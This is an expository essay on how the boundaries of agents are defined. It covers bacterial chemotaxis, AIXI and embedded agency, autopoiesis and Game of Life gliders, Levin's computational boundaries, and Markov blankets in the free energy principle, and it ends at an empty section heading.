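# Agent Boundaries: How They Emerge and What They Say About Agency and Preferences

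## What is an agent's boundary, and why does it need explaining?

An agent's boundary is whatever separates the inside of an acting system from its surroundings and carries the influences that pass between them. It need not be a physical surface. Most formal models of decision-making assume this boundary from the start, with an agent on one side and its environment on the other. A smaller literature, spread across theoretical biology, statistics, philosophy and artificial intelligence, tries to derive the boundary from how a system behaves.

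The difficulty appears even in a bacterium swimming towards sugar. *Escherichia coli* alternates between "runs", in which it swims roughly straight, and "tumbles", which turn it in a random direction. When no chemical is steering the cell, a run lasts about a second and a tumble about a tenth of a second, according to *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria*. *Rhizobial Chemotaxis and Motility Systems at Work in the Soil* explains that the cell is too small to compare the sugar at its front and back while swimming, so it compares concentrations over time. *Quantitative Modeling of Escherichia coli Chemotactic Motion* describes the chemistry. An enzyme called CheA attaches phosphate to a small protein, CheY, which then drifts to the motors of the flagella (the rotating filaments that drive the cell) and makes a tumble more likely. When sugar binds to a receptor protein in the membrane, the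 receptor suppresses CheA, so the cell tumbles less often and its runs last longer.

It is hard to say which of these molecules belong to the agent. CheY seems clearly part of it, and the water a millimetre away seems clearly outside. The membrane seems the natural boundary, but the flagella that push the cell extend beyond it. The receptors tend to do their sensing in the periplasm, the compartment between the cell's outer and inner membranes, so a sugar molecule can influence the cell's steering after crossing only the outer membrane. *A Multi-Scale Approach to Modeling E. coli Chemotaxis* describes how the motors run on protons that flow through the membrane, and a proton halfway through a motor is on neither side. Microscopy can show where each molecule is, but it can't by itself show which ones to count as the agent, because that depends on what we use the word "agent" for.

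### Agents, preferences and utility

An agent, in the broad sense these models need, is a system that one can usefully describe as choosing actions based on what it perceives and prefers. Philosophers often mean something narrower. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency*, the standard conception explains action in terms of intention, but beings incapable of intentional action also seem to show genuine agency. The environment is everything else in the modelled world. Actions are the agent's influence on the environment, and perceptions are the environment's influence on the agent.

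Preferences order outcomes from worse to better. A utility function represents that ordering by giving better outcomes higher numbers. When outcomes are uncertain, an agent can compare actions by their expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Suppose a cell has utility 3 in rich water and 1 in poor water. If it keeps running and has a 0.7 probability of reaching rich water, its expected utility is 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.4. If tumbling gives it even odds of rich or poor water, its expected utility is 2.0, so it should keep running.

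Biologists already describe bacteria in terms of preferences and decisions. *Multiple functions of flagellar motility and chemotaxis in bacterial physiology* describes them as swimming towards their "preferred environment", and *An Agent-Based Model of Signal Transduction in Bacterial Chemotaxis* describes their internal proteins as a logic circuit that decides on the response. Yet one can predict the swimming from two of those proteins, CheA and CheY, without mentioning preferences, so the success of this vocabulary does not show that anything in the cell corresponds to it.

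### The standard loop

The usual model of an agent is a loop in which actions go out and perceptions come in. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) defines this loop exactly. In each cycle, the agent emits an action that may depend on everything it has done and perceived so far, and the environment returns a perception that may depend on the same history plus the new action. Hutter models the two as Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes. They share one tape for actions and one for perceptions, and each has a private work tape that the other cannot access. The two shared tapes are the boundary, which holds by definition because the model gives the environment no way to rewrite the agent's private tape.

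So far the picture is symmetrical, as Hutter points out, and one could swap the labels "agent" and "environment" without changing anything. He breaks the symmetry by splitting each perception into an ordinary observation and a numerical reward, and by defining the agent's utility as the sum of its future rewards. A line between two sides, in other words, had not yet determined which side was the agent; the preferences did that. The reward also arrives from outside. Hutter's reason is that people will eventually be the environment and will want to dictate what is good. (Reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, has its own convention for where the line goes.)

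Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, is built on this loop. It does not know which environment it faces, so it considers every computable one, represented as a program that turns a sequence of actions into a sequence of perceptions. It discards the programs that conflict with its history and weights each remaining program by 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so a program ten bits longer counts for about a thousandth as much. Then it takes the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming it will keep choosing optimally afterwards. No computer can do this exactly, but AIXI defines ideal behaviour, and the definition makes sense only because the two shared tapes fix what counts as an action and what counts as a perception.

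We can calculate part of this interface instead of assuming it. *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns* (Biehl and Polani, 2017) starts with two interacting random processes, one for the agent's memory and one for the environment. Two environment states count as the same perception if, for every current state of the memory, they give the same probabilities for its next state. The same rule with memory and environment swapped defines the actions. Adding these perceptions and actions to the model leaves the probabilities of the original processes unchanged, so they capture exactly the influence that already passed between the agent and the environment.

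The rule still requires someone to divide the world into memory and environment first. If we draw the line at the bacterium's membrane, leaving the flagella outside, the action is the torque on the flagella. If we include the flagella, the action is the thrust on the water. If we draw the line tightly around CheA and CheY, the receptors become part of the environment and the action is the amount of phosphorylated CheY. Each division gives a good set of perceptions and actions, and the calculation gives us no reason to favour one.

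### Agents inside their own world

*Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, is the best-known statement of what the loop leaves out. It contrasts two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen, touches only the controller, and can hold the whole game in his head. Emmy acts in real life, from inside the world she has to model. She has no controller, is smaller than that world, can think about and alter herself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her. The paper calls agents like Alexei and AIXI "dualistic" and agents like Emmy, who have no interface given in advance, "embedded".

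Without a clear boundary between agent and environment, even choice is hard to define. Suppose an agent can take a five-dollar or a ten-dollar note, and knows its own workings well enough to be certain that it will take the five. To evaluate the other option, it asks how much money it would get given that it takes the ten. Answering requires a conditional probability, which the agent can't calculate because it would have to divide by the probability of taking the ten, which is zero. AIXI avoids this problem because its actions enter the environment from outside and it can try out any of them in its calculation. If an agent is slightly uncertain about what it will do, it can do the calculation, but the result can still be unreasonable. In another of Demski and Garrabrant's cases, an agent that almost always turns left expects to turn right only if a cosmic ray has damaged its circuits, so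 it evaluates turning right by what happens to damaged agents.

Their discussion of copies bears even more directly on the boundary. If two robots run the same program and have had the same experiences, whether one robot should reason as though its decision controls both depends on how we draw the boundary around "yourself". Where the boundary lies therefore changes what an agent should do, as well as how an observer should describe it.

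Hutter had already noticed a practical version of the difficulty. A robot that starts with no knowledge may work perfectly until its battery runs out, but then it can no longer learn about batteries, so it needs some built-in capacity to survive. Other agents also cause problems. AIXI's guarantees cover environments up to a certain level of computability, and AIXI itself is beyond that level. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that an environment containing a second AIXI may therefore not be among those the first one considers.

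*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examines the most direct way to try to repair AIXI, which is to let the same kind of program explain both the actions and the perceptions. If an adversary picks the actions, the modified agent can fail to learn even an environment that returns each action as the next perception. Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether the agent's own choices would ever produce the action sequences that cause this failure. After a standard rescaling of its probabilities, the agent does learn every deterministic computable environment. The history still alternates between slots for actions and slots for perceptions, so the modification makes the agent subject to the world's laws but does not change the interface between them.

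Other proposals embed the agent more deeply in its environment. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) treats the environment as a computation that also simulates the agent, but it still measures the agent's capabilities by its inputs and outputs. In their most extreme model, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring treat the agent as only a collection of bits on the environment's tape. This removes the privileged interface, but Wyeth and Hutter doubt that so few assumptions leave a useful theory of intelligence.

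### Stipulated and emergent boundaries

A boundary is stipulated when the modeller decides where it goes, as Hutter does with his tapes. It is emergent when it follows from how the parts of the system interact. "Emergent" has a stronger sense in philosophy. C. D. Broad's 1925 definition, quoted in Barandiaran's *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025), reserves the term for properties of a whole that nobody could deduce, even in theory, from complete knowledge of its parts in isolation or in other wholes. A boundary that is emergent in the sense used here need not meet that definition, because someone with a full description of the interactions might well be able to calculate it.

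Stipulating a boundary is often harmless. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, give the example of a table, pen, paper, computer and lamp, which are grouped as a "workplace" because the grouping is useful to whoever works there. They object to basing agency itself on such groupings. If a system is an agent only because an observer has marked it off, then the observer, who is also an agent, needs another observer to mark it off, and so on. They conclude that a genuine agent must define its own identity. The regress is a good reason to want an account in which some boundaries do not depend on observers. It does not show that any particular system has such a boundary, and it need not arise for a modeller who wants only a useful description.

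The laws of physics do not specify where an agent's boundary lies either. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (Biehl, 2017) observes that the same laws hold in a volume of space that contains a human and in one that does not, so whatever makes the human an agent must lie in how the contents of that volume are arranged and how they change.

It helps to separate three questions: where a boundary lies, what maintains it, and whether what lies inside has preferences. We can still locate the membrane of a cell that has just died, though nothing repairs it any longer. We can describe a thermostat as preferring a certain temperature, but a factory made its casing and an electrician replaces it. Biehl requires that each part of an entity make the other parts more probable, and notes that soap bubbles meet this condition without being agents.

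Barandiaran and colleagues connect the questions more closely by defining an agent as a system that marks itself off from its surroundings, is the active source of its interactions with them, and regulates those interactions by norms, or standards of better and worse. The second condition is hard to pin down. We can't always identify the agent as the side that supplies the energy, because a gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind and steers with slight movements of its wings. Looking for the side whose changes come first and predict changes in the other can also fail, because the usual statistical measures of influence rely on assumptions that living systems need not satisfy, such as that a process's statistics stay constant over time.

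### Causal graphs and shared information

Most attempts to find emergent boundaries begin with a causal graph, a diagram with a point for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows into it. Each variable has a rule that gives the probability of each of its values, given its parents' values. Multiplying these rules together gives the probability of every possible state of the whole system.

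Two observers each write down the result of a fair coin flip, b. Each copy is correct with probability 0.9, and neither observer sees the other's copy. The graph has an arrow from b to each copy and none between the copies.

| What the two copies show | Probability before looking at b | Probability given that b is heads |
|---|---|---|
| Both heads | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| Both tails | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| First heads, second tails | 0.09 | 0.09 |
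| First tails, second heads | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The copies agree 82% of the time, because both are right with probability 0.81 and both are wrong with probability 0.01. Someone who sees heads on the second copy should therefore raise the chance of heads on the first from 50% to 82%. For someone who has seen that the coin is heads, that chance is 90%, whatever the second copy shows. This is conditional independence, which means that once b is known, seeing one copy doesn't help predict the other. Every entry in the right-hand column is the product of two separate probabilities, such as 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

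Mutual information measures how much you learn about one variable by observing another. For variables X and Y, it is the sum, over all pairs of values, of p(x,y) × log₂[p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))]. The unit is the bit, which is the amount you learn from seeing a fair coin land. Each copy shares about 0.53 bits with the coin, and the two copies share about 0.32 bits with each other. Conditional mutual information is the same quantity computed with a third variable held fixed, then averaged over that variable's values. The conditional mutual information between the copies given b is exactly zero.

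The coin screens one observer off from the other, and a cell's surface might screen its interior off from the water outside in the same way. This is the idea behind the Markov blanket, a set of variables that makes a system's inside and outside conditionally independent. But nobody would call the coin a boundary of either observer. Screening-off is a pattern in the probabilities, and it can occur where there is no agent and nothing anyone would call an inside.

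The result also depends on which variables one holds fixed. The two copies share no information given the coin alone. But if a referee reports only whether the copies match, then given both the coin and that report, either copy determines the other, and they share about 0.26 bits.

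## How do cells make a boundary, and how do many cells come to share one?

Reactions inside a living cell produce the molecules of its membrane, and the membrane keeps the reacting molecules close enough together for the reactions to continue. In the early 1970s the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed that this circular process distinguishes living things, and named it autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self-production".

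In *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis* (2020), the cognitive scientist Randall Beer separates the definition into two requirements. Self-production means a network of processes makes components whose interactions keep the network going. Self-individuation means the system builds and maintains its own boundary as an essential part of its operation. A printing press meets neither requirement, because it produces pages rather than presses, and people made its casing.

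The definition does not mention any particular molecule. Maturana and Varela distinguish a thing's organisation, the relations that must hold for it to be the kind of thing it is, from its structure, the parts that currently stand in those relations. Beer (2014), in *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*, illustrates this with a pressure vessel. The requirement that its walls contain the gas belongs to its organisation, while the constantly changing positions and speeds of the molecules belong to its structure. A cell can likewise replace its molecules and remain the same cell as long as its organisation lasts. *A Factory that Makes Itself*, Beer's commentary on the original paper, describes the two more common ways to define life, by listing its ingredients or by listing characteristics such as metabolism and growth.

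This partly answers the question of which molecules belong to the bacterium. The membrane and the enzymes do, because the network makes them and needs them. A sugar molecule that has just crossed the outer membrane does not, at least until the cell builds its atoms into something. The flagella are harder to classify, because the network makes them but the bacterium can live without them in rich broth.

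### The 1974 simulation

Varela, Maturana and Uribe (1974), in *Autopoiesis*, illustrated the idea with a computer simulation of a minimal case. Its world is a flat grid. Most squares hold a particle of substrate, the raw material, and one holds a catalyst. The simulation then runs through five kinds of event:

1. When two substrate particles lie next to the catalyst, they can fuse into a single "link". This leaves one square empty and the catalyst unchanged.
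2. Links that meet can bond to one another, each to at most two others, so they form chains that do not branch. Because the catalyst makes links only in its own neighbourhood, a chain may close into a ring around it.
3. Substrate can pass through the ring, but links and the catalyst cannot. Raw material therefore keeps arriving, and new links build up inside.
4. Any link can decay back into two substrate particles. If the link was part of the ring, its decay leaves a gap.
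5. A spare link from inside can drift into the gap and bond to the loose ends, which closes the ring again.

*Simulated Autopoiesis in Liquid Automata* (2024) includes a simulation based closely on Varela's algorithm, in which the first bonds are scattered but eventually join into a closed boundary around the catalyst. The boundary helps repair itself by keeping in spare links that would otherwise drift away before a gap opened.

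The rules in the 1974 paper are not enough to produce this behaviour. When McMullin and Varela rebuilt the model in *Rediscovering Computational Autopoiesis*, they found that it needed another rule, chain-based bond inhibition, which they discovered only by examining unpublished source code for an early version. This rule stops free links from bonding with each other while they are next to an existing chain. Without it, the spare links inside the ring clump together and can no longer move to a gap. Barry McMullin's 1997 review of the algorithm also discusses significant discrepancies between the algorithm and the results published with it. The rebuilt model does produce rings that form spontaneously and persist, so the idea still works, but a catalyst that makes links and a ring that contains them do not guarantee a lasting boundary.

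Von Kamp (2002), in *Self-reproducing entities in an artificial chemistry*, argues that the entities in the original model are not autopoietic at all. One shortfall is that the rules above produce links but never a catalyst, so the network does not make the component that everything else depends on. Von Kamp's extended version adds autocatalysis (reactions whose products speed up their own production), flexible membranes and a way for the entities to divide. He accepts these entities as autopoietic but concludes that autopoiesis alone does not give a system much autonomy.

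### Which squares belong to a glider?

Real cells are too complicated for anyone to list everything that could happen to them, so Beer studies the glider, a pattern in John Conway's Game of Life. The game is a grid of squares, each on or off, that all update at once. An on square stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and an off square turns on if exactly three are. All other squares are off at the next step. A glider has five on squares, and its pattern reappears every four updates, one square further along a diagonal.

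Beer's glider includes the 17 off squares that neighbour the five on squares, though most people would count only the on squares. The on squares can reproduce the pattern only if those neighbours are off, and the on squares help determine what the neighbours do next. The 17 off squares also form a kind of boundary around the pattern. A glider soon leaves its original squares, so Beer needs a rule for when a later glider is the same one. He counts it as the same if, one update later, it lies entirely within the region that the earlier glider could have influenced.

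Another 24 squares surround these 22, and they can be on or off in 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, different ways. Beer placed a glider in each of these surroundings and checked whether a glider was still there one update later. He did this for both of the shapes that an undisturbed glider alternates between, the "wedge" and the "rocket". Rotating and reflecting the results covers all 16 of the glider's configurations.

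| Shape before the update | What happens | Number of surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Wedge | Continues as if undisturbed | 8,320 |
| Wedge | Stays a wedge and keeps its direction of travel | 21,112 |
| Wedge | Becomes a rocket and reverses direction | 43,008 |
| Wedge | Disintegrates | 16,704,776 |
| Rocket | Continues as if undisturbed | 15,456 |
| Rocket | Stays a rocket and changes direction | 7,040 |
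| Rocket | Disintegrates | 16,754,720 |

So 99.57% of surroundings destroy a wedge and 99.87% destroy a rocket. The outcome depends on the glider's form as well as its surroundings, since some surroundings only turn a wedge but destroy a rocket. Maturana and Varela call the set of interactions a system can undergo without losing its identity its "cognitive domain", though Beer notes that the term is controversial and that "domain of interactions" would be more neutral.

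A glider that survives one update may not survive the next. Beer also placed a wedge in each of the 72,440 surroundings it can survive for one update, left the rest of the grid empty, and ran the game's rules. The wedge survived a second update in only 4,458 cases, and more than ten updates in 2,241.

In *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul (2024) derive the same pattern of survival without trying every case. They treat each update of a square as a process that takes in the states of a three-by-three block and produces the next state of the middle square, which then feeds into neighbouring processes. For a glider in arbitrary surroundings, the full network has 5,912 dependencies between 352 processes, 32 of which are for "waste" squares that the glider leaves behind. An algorithm fits the processes together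 until it has recovered the glider's spatial layout. From this layout, they work out which surroundings the glider can survive.

The glider's edge therefore follows from how its parts interact, which makes it an emergent boundary. But the researchers chose to study a glider before they extracted its network, and they chose to count any disruption of the organisation as death. Beer and colleagues point out that the line between viable and fatal surroundings would move if a pattern that fell apart and immediately re-formed counted as a survivor. Their method is also limited to worlds made of discrete squares. *Biological Organisation and Viability* (Gaul, 2025) extends it to a broader family of grid worlds and then to a continuous one.

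It is debatable whether a glider has a boundary in the same sense as a cell. The ring in the 1974 model holds the links in, whereas a glider's off squares don't hold anything in or keep anything out. *Simulated Autopoiesis in Liquid Automata* makes this objection, and the death rates in Beer's experiment support it. The criteria also cover objects that do very little. *Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life* (2020) reports that Beer also counts the "block", a two-by-two square of on squares, as autopoietic. Left alone, a block never changes, because each of its squares has three on neighbours and so stays on, while no square outside it has more than two and so they all stay off. If a block produces and bounds itself, then a system can do both without doing anything we would call acting.

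### From a membrane to an agent

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde set three conditions for agency that help identify what is missing. The conditions are individuality (the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings), interactional asymmetry (it is the active source of its interactions) and normativity (it regulates those interactions by norms).

An empty bubble of membrane fails all three, because nothing inside it makes the membrane. The ring in the 1974 model comes much closer to individuality, if we set aside the unexplained catalyst. The ring can also repair itself, but that isn't enough to give it asymmetry or normativity. Substrate drifts in at random, and the catalyst doesn't make more links when the ring breaks. Breaks get repaired because spare links are usually nearby.

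*E. coli* does more, because it changes how it swims in response to sugar and so affects which surroundings it encounters. Barandiaran and colleagues think agency can begin at about this level of complexity. They count even some minimal protocell models as agents, provided the protocell helps sustain itself by adjusting its exchanges with its surroundings.

Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, separate two of these conditions. They argue that explaining how a system initiates an action requires a cause inside the system, which presupposes a boundary between the system and its environment. The system need not have drawn that boundary itself. They also report McGregor's 2016 criticism that the three conditions are hard to state mathematically. McGregor prefers to ask whether an outside observer can usefully interpret a system as an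 agent.

Another objection, from *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life*, is that a system cannot be semi-autopoietic, although life seems to allow intermediate cases. This creates a further problem for anyone interested in preferences. The only standard that autopoiesis implies is survival, and a starving cell and a well-fed cell both meet it for now. Preferences need finer distinctions because they rank many outcomes that an agent could survive.

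Ezequiel Di Paolo made this point in 2005 and proposed adding a further property, adaptivity. Beer quotes his definition of it as an organism's capacity to "regulate itself with respect to the boundaries of its own viability". An adaptive cell responds differently to changes that bring it closer to death and to changes that take it further away, before it is in immediate danger. Conditions can then be better or worse for a cell that is still alive. The proposal leaves autopoiesis itself all-or-nothing and puts the degrees into what the living system does. (Information measures of individuality instead allow degrees in how far something is an individual at all.)

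Beer doubts that autopoiesis needs the addition. Different surroundings that a glider survives can leave it in different states, and its state affects what it can survive next. A glider in the wedge state can survive more than three times as many surroundings as one in the rocket state. Beer interprets these differences as implicit valuations of the glider's situation, and argues that a system's ordinary dynamics can be adaptive without a separate mechanism for adapting.

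Beer's argument shows that a glider can be more or less vulnerable, but Di Paolo's account of adaptivity requires the system to regulate itself. An undisturbed glider alternates between a wedge and a more fragile rocket at each update, and does nothing to spend less time as a rocket. Beer is more persuasive when he argues that an adaptive system need not detect the limits of its own viability. A glider's survival depends partly on a second ring of 32 squares, which it cannot sense. Beer and colleagues cite earlier models in which a system keeps itself alive by sensing an adequate stand-in for what it needs, though such behaviour may be more fragile. In *E. coli*, for example, receptors respond to sugar outside the cell, not to how close the cell is to starving, and the response usually helps because sugar is usually food. Adaptivity in this sense gives a cell something to regulate, but whether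 it amounts to having preferences depends on how much a preference must explain.

### How many cells come to act as one

Two gliders can come close to sharing a boundary. Beer found an arrangement in which two gliders, helped by some extra "on" squares around them, each enter a different configuration than they would have alone. They then travel together with their boundaries overlapping. The pair is still not a single agent, because after that first change each glider moves exactly as it would alone.

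The cells of an animal's body depend on one another. In *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* (2019), Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, asks how such cells come to form one individual. He answers by defining an individual through the goals it can pursue. A system's "computational boundary" is the range in space and time of the states it works to bring about. A system has a goal in this sense if it acts, consciously or not, to reach a certain state and corrects for disturbances on the way.

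This computational boundary encloses states of affairs, not molecules. When *E. coli* steers towards sugar, the relevant states are a few seconds' swim away, far outside its membrane. When a salamander loses a leg, cells at the stump multiply and specialise over weeks until the leg is complete, then stop. Each cell is far smaller than a leg. If we describe the tissue as working towards a complete leg, its computational boundary extends much further than that of any cell in it.

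These boundaries can also be nested. A cell that regulates its own acidity has a small boundary, and the tissue it helps form has a larger one. Levin's later paper *Bioelectric networks* (2023) says that our goals, preferences and memories belong to the whole and not to its parts. So the question of where the agent ends may have several correct answers, depending on which goal we have in mind.

Levin's proposed mechanism relies on gap junctions, protein channels that let ions and small molecules pass between the interiors of neighbouring cells. A hormone from elsewhere in the body usually binds to a receptor, so the cell can treat it as an outside signal. An ion that comes through a gap junction directly enters the cell, with nothing to mark which cell it came from. Levin's *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* compares this sharing to a regulated fusion of the cells.

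In Levin's account, a lone cell senses its immediate surroundings and has a little memory and some ability to anticipate. Connected cells can respond to conditions further away and, as a network, have more capacity for memory and prediction, so they can work towards a wider range of states. Levin presents this as a hypothesis about how many competent cells evolved to act as one larger self. He also suggests that the process can reverse, shrinking the boundary of the self.

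Levin applies this idea to cancer. A tumour cell multiplies in ways that harm the body. On his reading, it has stopped taking part in the body's larger goals and returned to goals on the scale of a single cell, so the rest of the body has become part of its environment. If he is right, the boundary that matters for agency can change without the cell's membrane moving.

This reading goes beyond what an experiment on gap junctions could show. If researchers blocked the junctions in a group of regenerating animals, and many more of them grew the wrong body part than in a similar untreated group, that would be good evidence that communication through the junctions helps control anatomy. If blocking the junctions also produced more tumours, and restoring them reduced the number, that would be evidence that isolation contributes to cancer. Neither result would show that the tissue had a goal or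 that the tumour cells' selves had shrunk. A biologist could explain both by saying that the junctions carry signals that limit growth, and that cells without those signals keep dividing.

Evidence that a tissue has goals would have to show that it compensates for different starting points. If cells reach the same anatomy from many starting points, including ones rare in nature, then treating that anatomy as their goal lets us predict something that a list of fixed steps might miss. Reliable development from the usual starting point is weaker evidence, because physical effects such as surface tension also give masses of cells some regular shapes.

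Levin's account starts with goals and uses them to decide what counts as one individual, whereas autopoiesis starts with a boundary and has trouble deriving standards of better and worse from it. Hutter similarly needed rewards to settle which side of his loop was the agent. But we can't measure how far a system's goals extend until we have decided which cells to observe and what would count as those cells correcting a disturbance. Two biologists who group the same cells differently could then find different goals, and therefore different selves.

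## Can statistical independence define a boundary?

Levin's way of finding an agent works only once someone has chosen which cells to watch. Markov blankets seem to avoid that choice. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once known, makes a system's inside statistically independent of its outside. One can calculate this independence from probabilities without first deciding what the system is trying to do. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced blankets in 1988 to simplify calculations, and the neuroscientist Karl Friston later used them to describe what separates any lasting thing from its surroundings.

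### Pearl's blanket

Pearl defined blankets for causal graphs without loops. The blanket of a variable consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. If you know all their values, nothing else in the graph helps you predict the variable.

Here is a simplified version of how *E. coli* steers, with six variables:

- sugar → receptor → CheY → tumble → new direction
- proton flow → tumble

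CheY has one parent, the receptor, and one child, the tumble. Proton flow is the tumble's other parent, because the motors need protons to turn. These three variables are CheY's blanket, and the sugar and the new direction are outside it.

Proton flow has no effect on CheY, but it is included because it can give us information about CheY once we know whether the cell tumbled. Suppose the receptor's state leaves an even chance that CheY is active, protons flow half the time regardless of CheY, and the cell tumbles exactly when CheY is active and protons are flowing. If the cell doesn't tumble, three equally likely cases remain, and CheY is active in one of them. If we then learn that protons are flowing, the probability that CheY is active drops from a third to zero, because the cell would have tumbled if CheY were active.

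The saving can be large, since the blanket of one variable in a network of thousands may contain only a handful of others. But the blanket depends on which variable we pick. If we pick the tumble instead, the blanket is CheY, proton flow and the new direction, so CheY moves from the inside to the blanket. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues demonstrate this on a graph of twenty variables and conclude that we can identify the blanket only after deciding what counts as internal.

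### Friston's blanket

Agents and their surroundings affect each other in a loop, but Pearl's graphs don't allow loops. One solution is to give each variable a separate point for each moment, so the graph can show a tumble now affecting the sugar at the receptor a second later. Friston instead describes the loop with equations and divides the blanket into sensory states and active states.

| States | Rate of change | Example in a bacterium |
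|---|---|---|
| External (y) | f_y(y, s, a) + noise | Sugar around the cell |
| Sensory (s) | f_s(y, s, a) + noise | Receptors |
| Active (a) | f_a(s, a, x) + noise | Flagella |
| Internal (x) | f_x(s, a, x) + noise | CheY |

Each f is a rule that gives the average direction of change from the states in brackets. External states do not appear in the rules for active and internal states, and internal states do not appear in the rules for sensory and external states. Sugar can therefore affect CheY only through the receptors and the flagella. Even this simple cell doesn't fit perfectly, because enzymes inside it adjust the sensitivity of the receptors. To keep the scheme, a modeller would have to count part of each receptor as internal.

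The table describes influences, whereas a Markov blanket is defined by probabilities. If b stands for the sensory and active states together, the blanket condition is p(x, y | b) = p(x | b) × p(y | b). This condition is symmetrical, so it doesn't show which way the influences run. The mathematician Andrew Critch measures the influence in each direction separately. In his earlier work, Friston suggested that the pattern of influences would naturally produce the independence. Much of the later dispute is about whether it does.

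### From a blanket to inference

According to the free energy principle, one can describe a persisting system with a blanket as inferring the causes of what it senses. Suppose the state of a bacterium's receptors makes it 90% likely that the nearby water is rich in sugar. The cell "infers" this if its internal state corresponds, under some fixed code, to a probability distribution q that is close to 90% rich and 10% poor. This description doesn't require the cell to calculate anything.

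Free energy measures how far the system is from this ideal:

F = −log₂ p(b) + D(q ‖ p(y | b))

The first term is the surprise of the blanket state, which is high when that state is improbable. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over external states of q(y) × log₂[q(y) / p(y | b)]. It is zero when q equals the true conditional distribution and positive otherwise. If the receptor state has probability ¼, its surprise is 2 bits. An internal state that codes for even odds of rich and poor water adds 0.74 bits, for a free energy of 2.74 bits, while one that codes for 90% adds nothing. So a system whose internal states move towards lower free energy appears to infer the external states.

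Friston wants to show that systems with blankets do this without anyone having designed them to. His argument needs three things:

1. The system must have a steady-state density. It keeps moving, but the probability p(z) of finding it in any particular state z no longer changes. Its average motion then has the form f(z) = (Q − Γ)∇[−log p(z)], where ∇ gives the direction of steepest increase. The Γ part depends on the noise and pushes the system towards more probable states, as gravity pulls a marble to the bottom of a bowl. The Q part, called solenoidal flow, carries the marble around the bowl at a constant height.
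2. The inside and outside must be conditionally independent in that density, given the present state of the blanket.
3. There must be a synchronisation map, a smooth rule that takes the most likely internal state, given the blanket, to the most likely external state. If each receptor state goes with its own typical level of CheY and of sugar, we can work out one level from the other. If two receptor states share a typical level of CheY but go with different levels of sugar, we can't.

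For any given blanket state, the average motion of the external states then points towards lower free energy, as long as solenoidal flow doesn't couple them to the rest of the system. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (Friston, 2019) excludes such coupling between internal and external states. The map translates the motion of the most likely external state into motion of the most likely internal state, which therefore seems to descend the same free energy gradient.

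This argument depends less on the blanket than it seems to. Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) show in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* that in linear systems (those where every influence is proportional to its cause), a synchronisation map can exist whether or not the variables in between form a blanket. The inside of a system can therefore track the outside without being conditionally independent of it.

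### Why a missing link is not enough

Imagine a surface that shows a new coin flip every minute. One variable inside and one outside each copy the previous flip, and each copy is correct with probability 0.9. Neither variable affects the other. Friston's equations allow this arrangement because active states can influence both sides.

The two copies still agree 82% of the time and share 0.32 bits of information, just like the two observers of a single coin. The inside and outside are correlated because both copied an earlier flip of the surface. Looking at the surface now doesn't reduce that correlation, because the current flip is independent of the earlier one.

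The same thing happens in continuous systems when each side keeps a trace of earlier influences. Suppose a surface variable b pushes on both x and y with strength c. Left alone, all three variables return to zero at the same rate, and each receives independent noise of equal strength. At steady state, the correlation between x and y with b held fixed is c² / (4 + c²). This correlation is 0.0025 when c is 0.1, but 0.2 when c is 1 and 0.5 when c is 2.

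*Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues, 2022) explains why this leak disappears at thermodynamic equilibrium, where every transition happens as often as its reverse. If the inside and outside interact only through the blanket, the system's energy is the sum of one part that depends on x and b and another that depends on b and y. A state's probability depends exponentially on its energy, so the sum becomes a product, which makes x and y independent given b. But living cells are not at equilibrium, because they need energy and matter flowing through them to stay alive. In the small networks studied in the paper, the leak tended to be larger further from equilibrium.

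### Independence over whole histories

If we knew everything the surface had ever shown, we could learn nothing more about either copy from the other. This suggests defining the blanket using paths, the histories of variables over some period, instead of their states at one moment. *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency* (Sandved-Smith and Da Costa, 2024) does this by requiring the internal and external paths to be independent given the blanket's path.

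Missing links do guarantee this kind of independence if the noise on each of the four kinds of state is memoryless and independent of the noise on the others, and if the inside and outside start out independent given the blanket. The probability of a whole history is then a product of two factors, one involving only the external and blanket paths and the other only the internal and blanket paths. The system doesn't have to be in a steady state.

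Friston's division of the blanket into sensory and active states matters because it prevents any blanket variable from taking direct input from both sides. Without that restriction, the surface could record whether the inside and outside match. Anyone who knew that record could learn about one side from the other, just as the referee's report made the two coin copies informative about each other. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa first give a looser set of equations, in which both sides can influence the same blanket variable, and say that these too guarantee a blanket if the noise is independent, but the record of matches is a counterexample.

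The path version preserves independence by defining the blanket as the boundary's history instead of its present state. A biologist who knew the present state of every molecule in a cell's membrane might still learn about the cell's interior by examining the water outside. The interior and the water would be independent only given the membrane's history, and the biologist would have to choose when that history began and ended.

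### Gaps in the derivation

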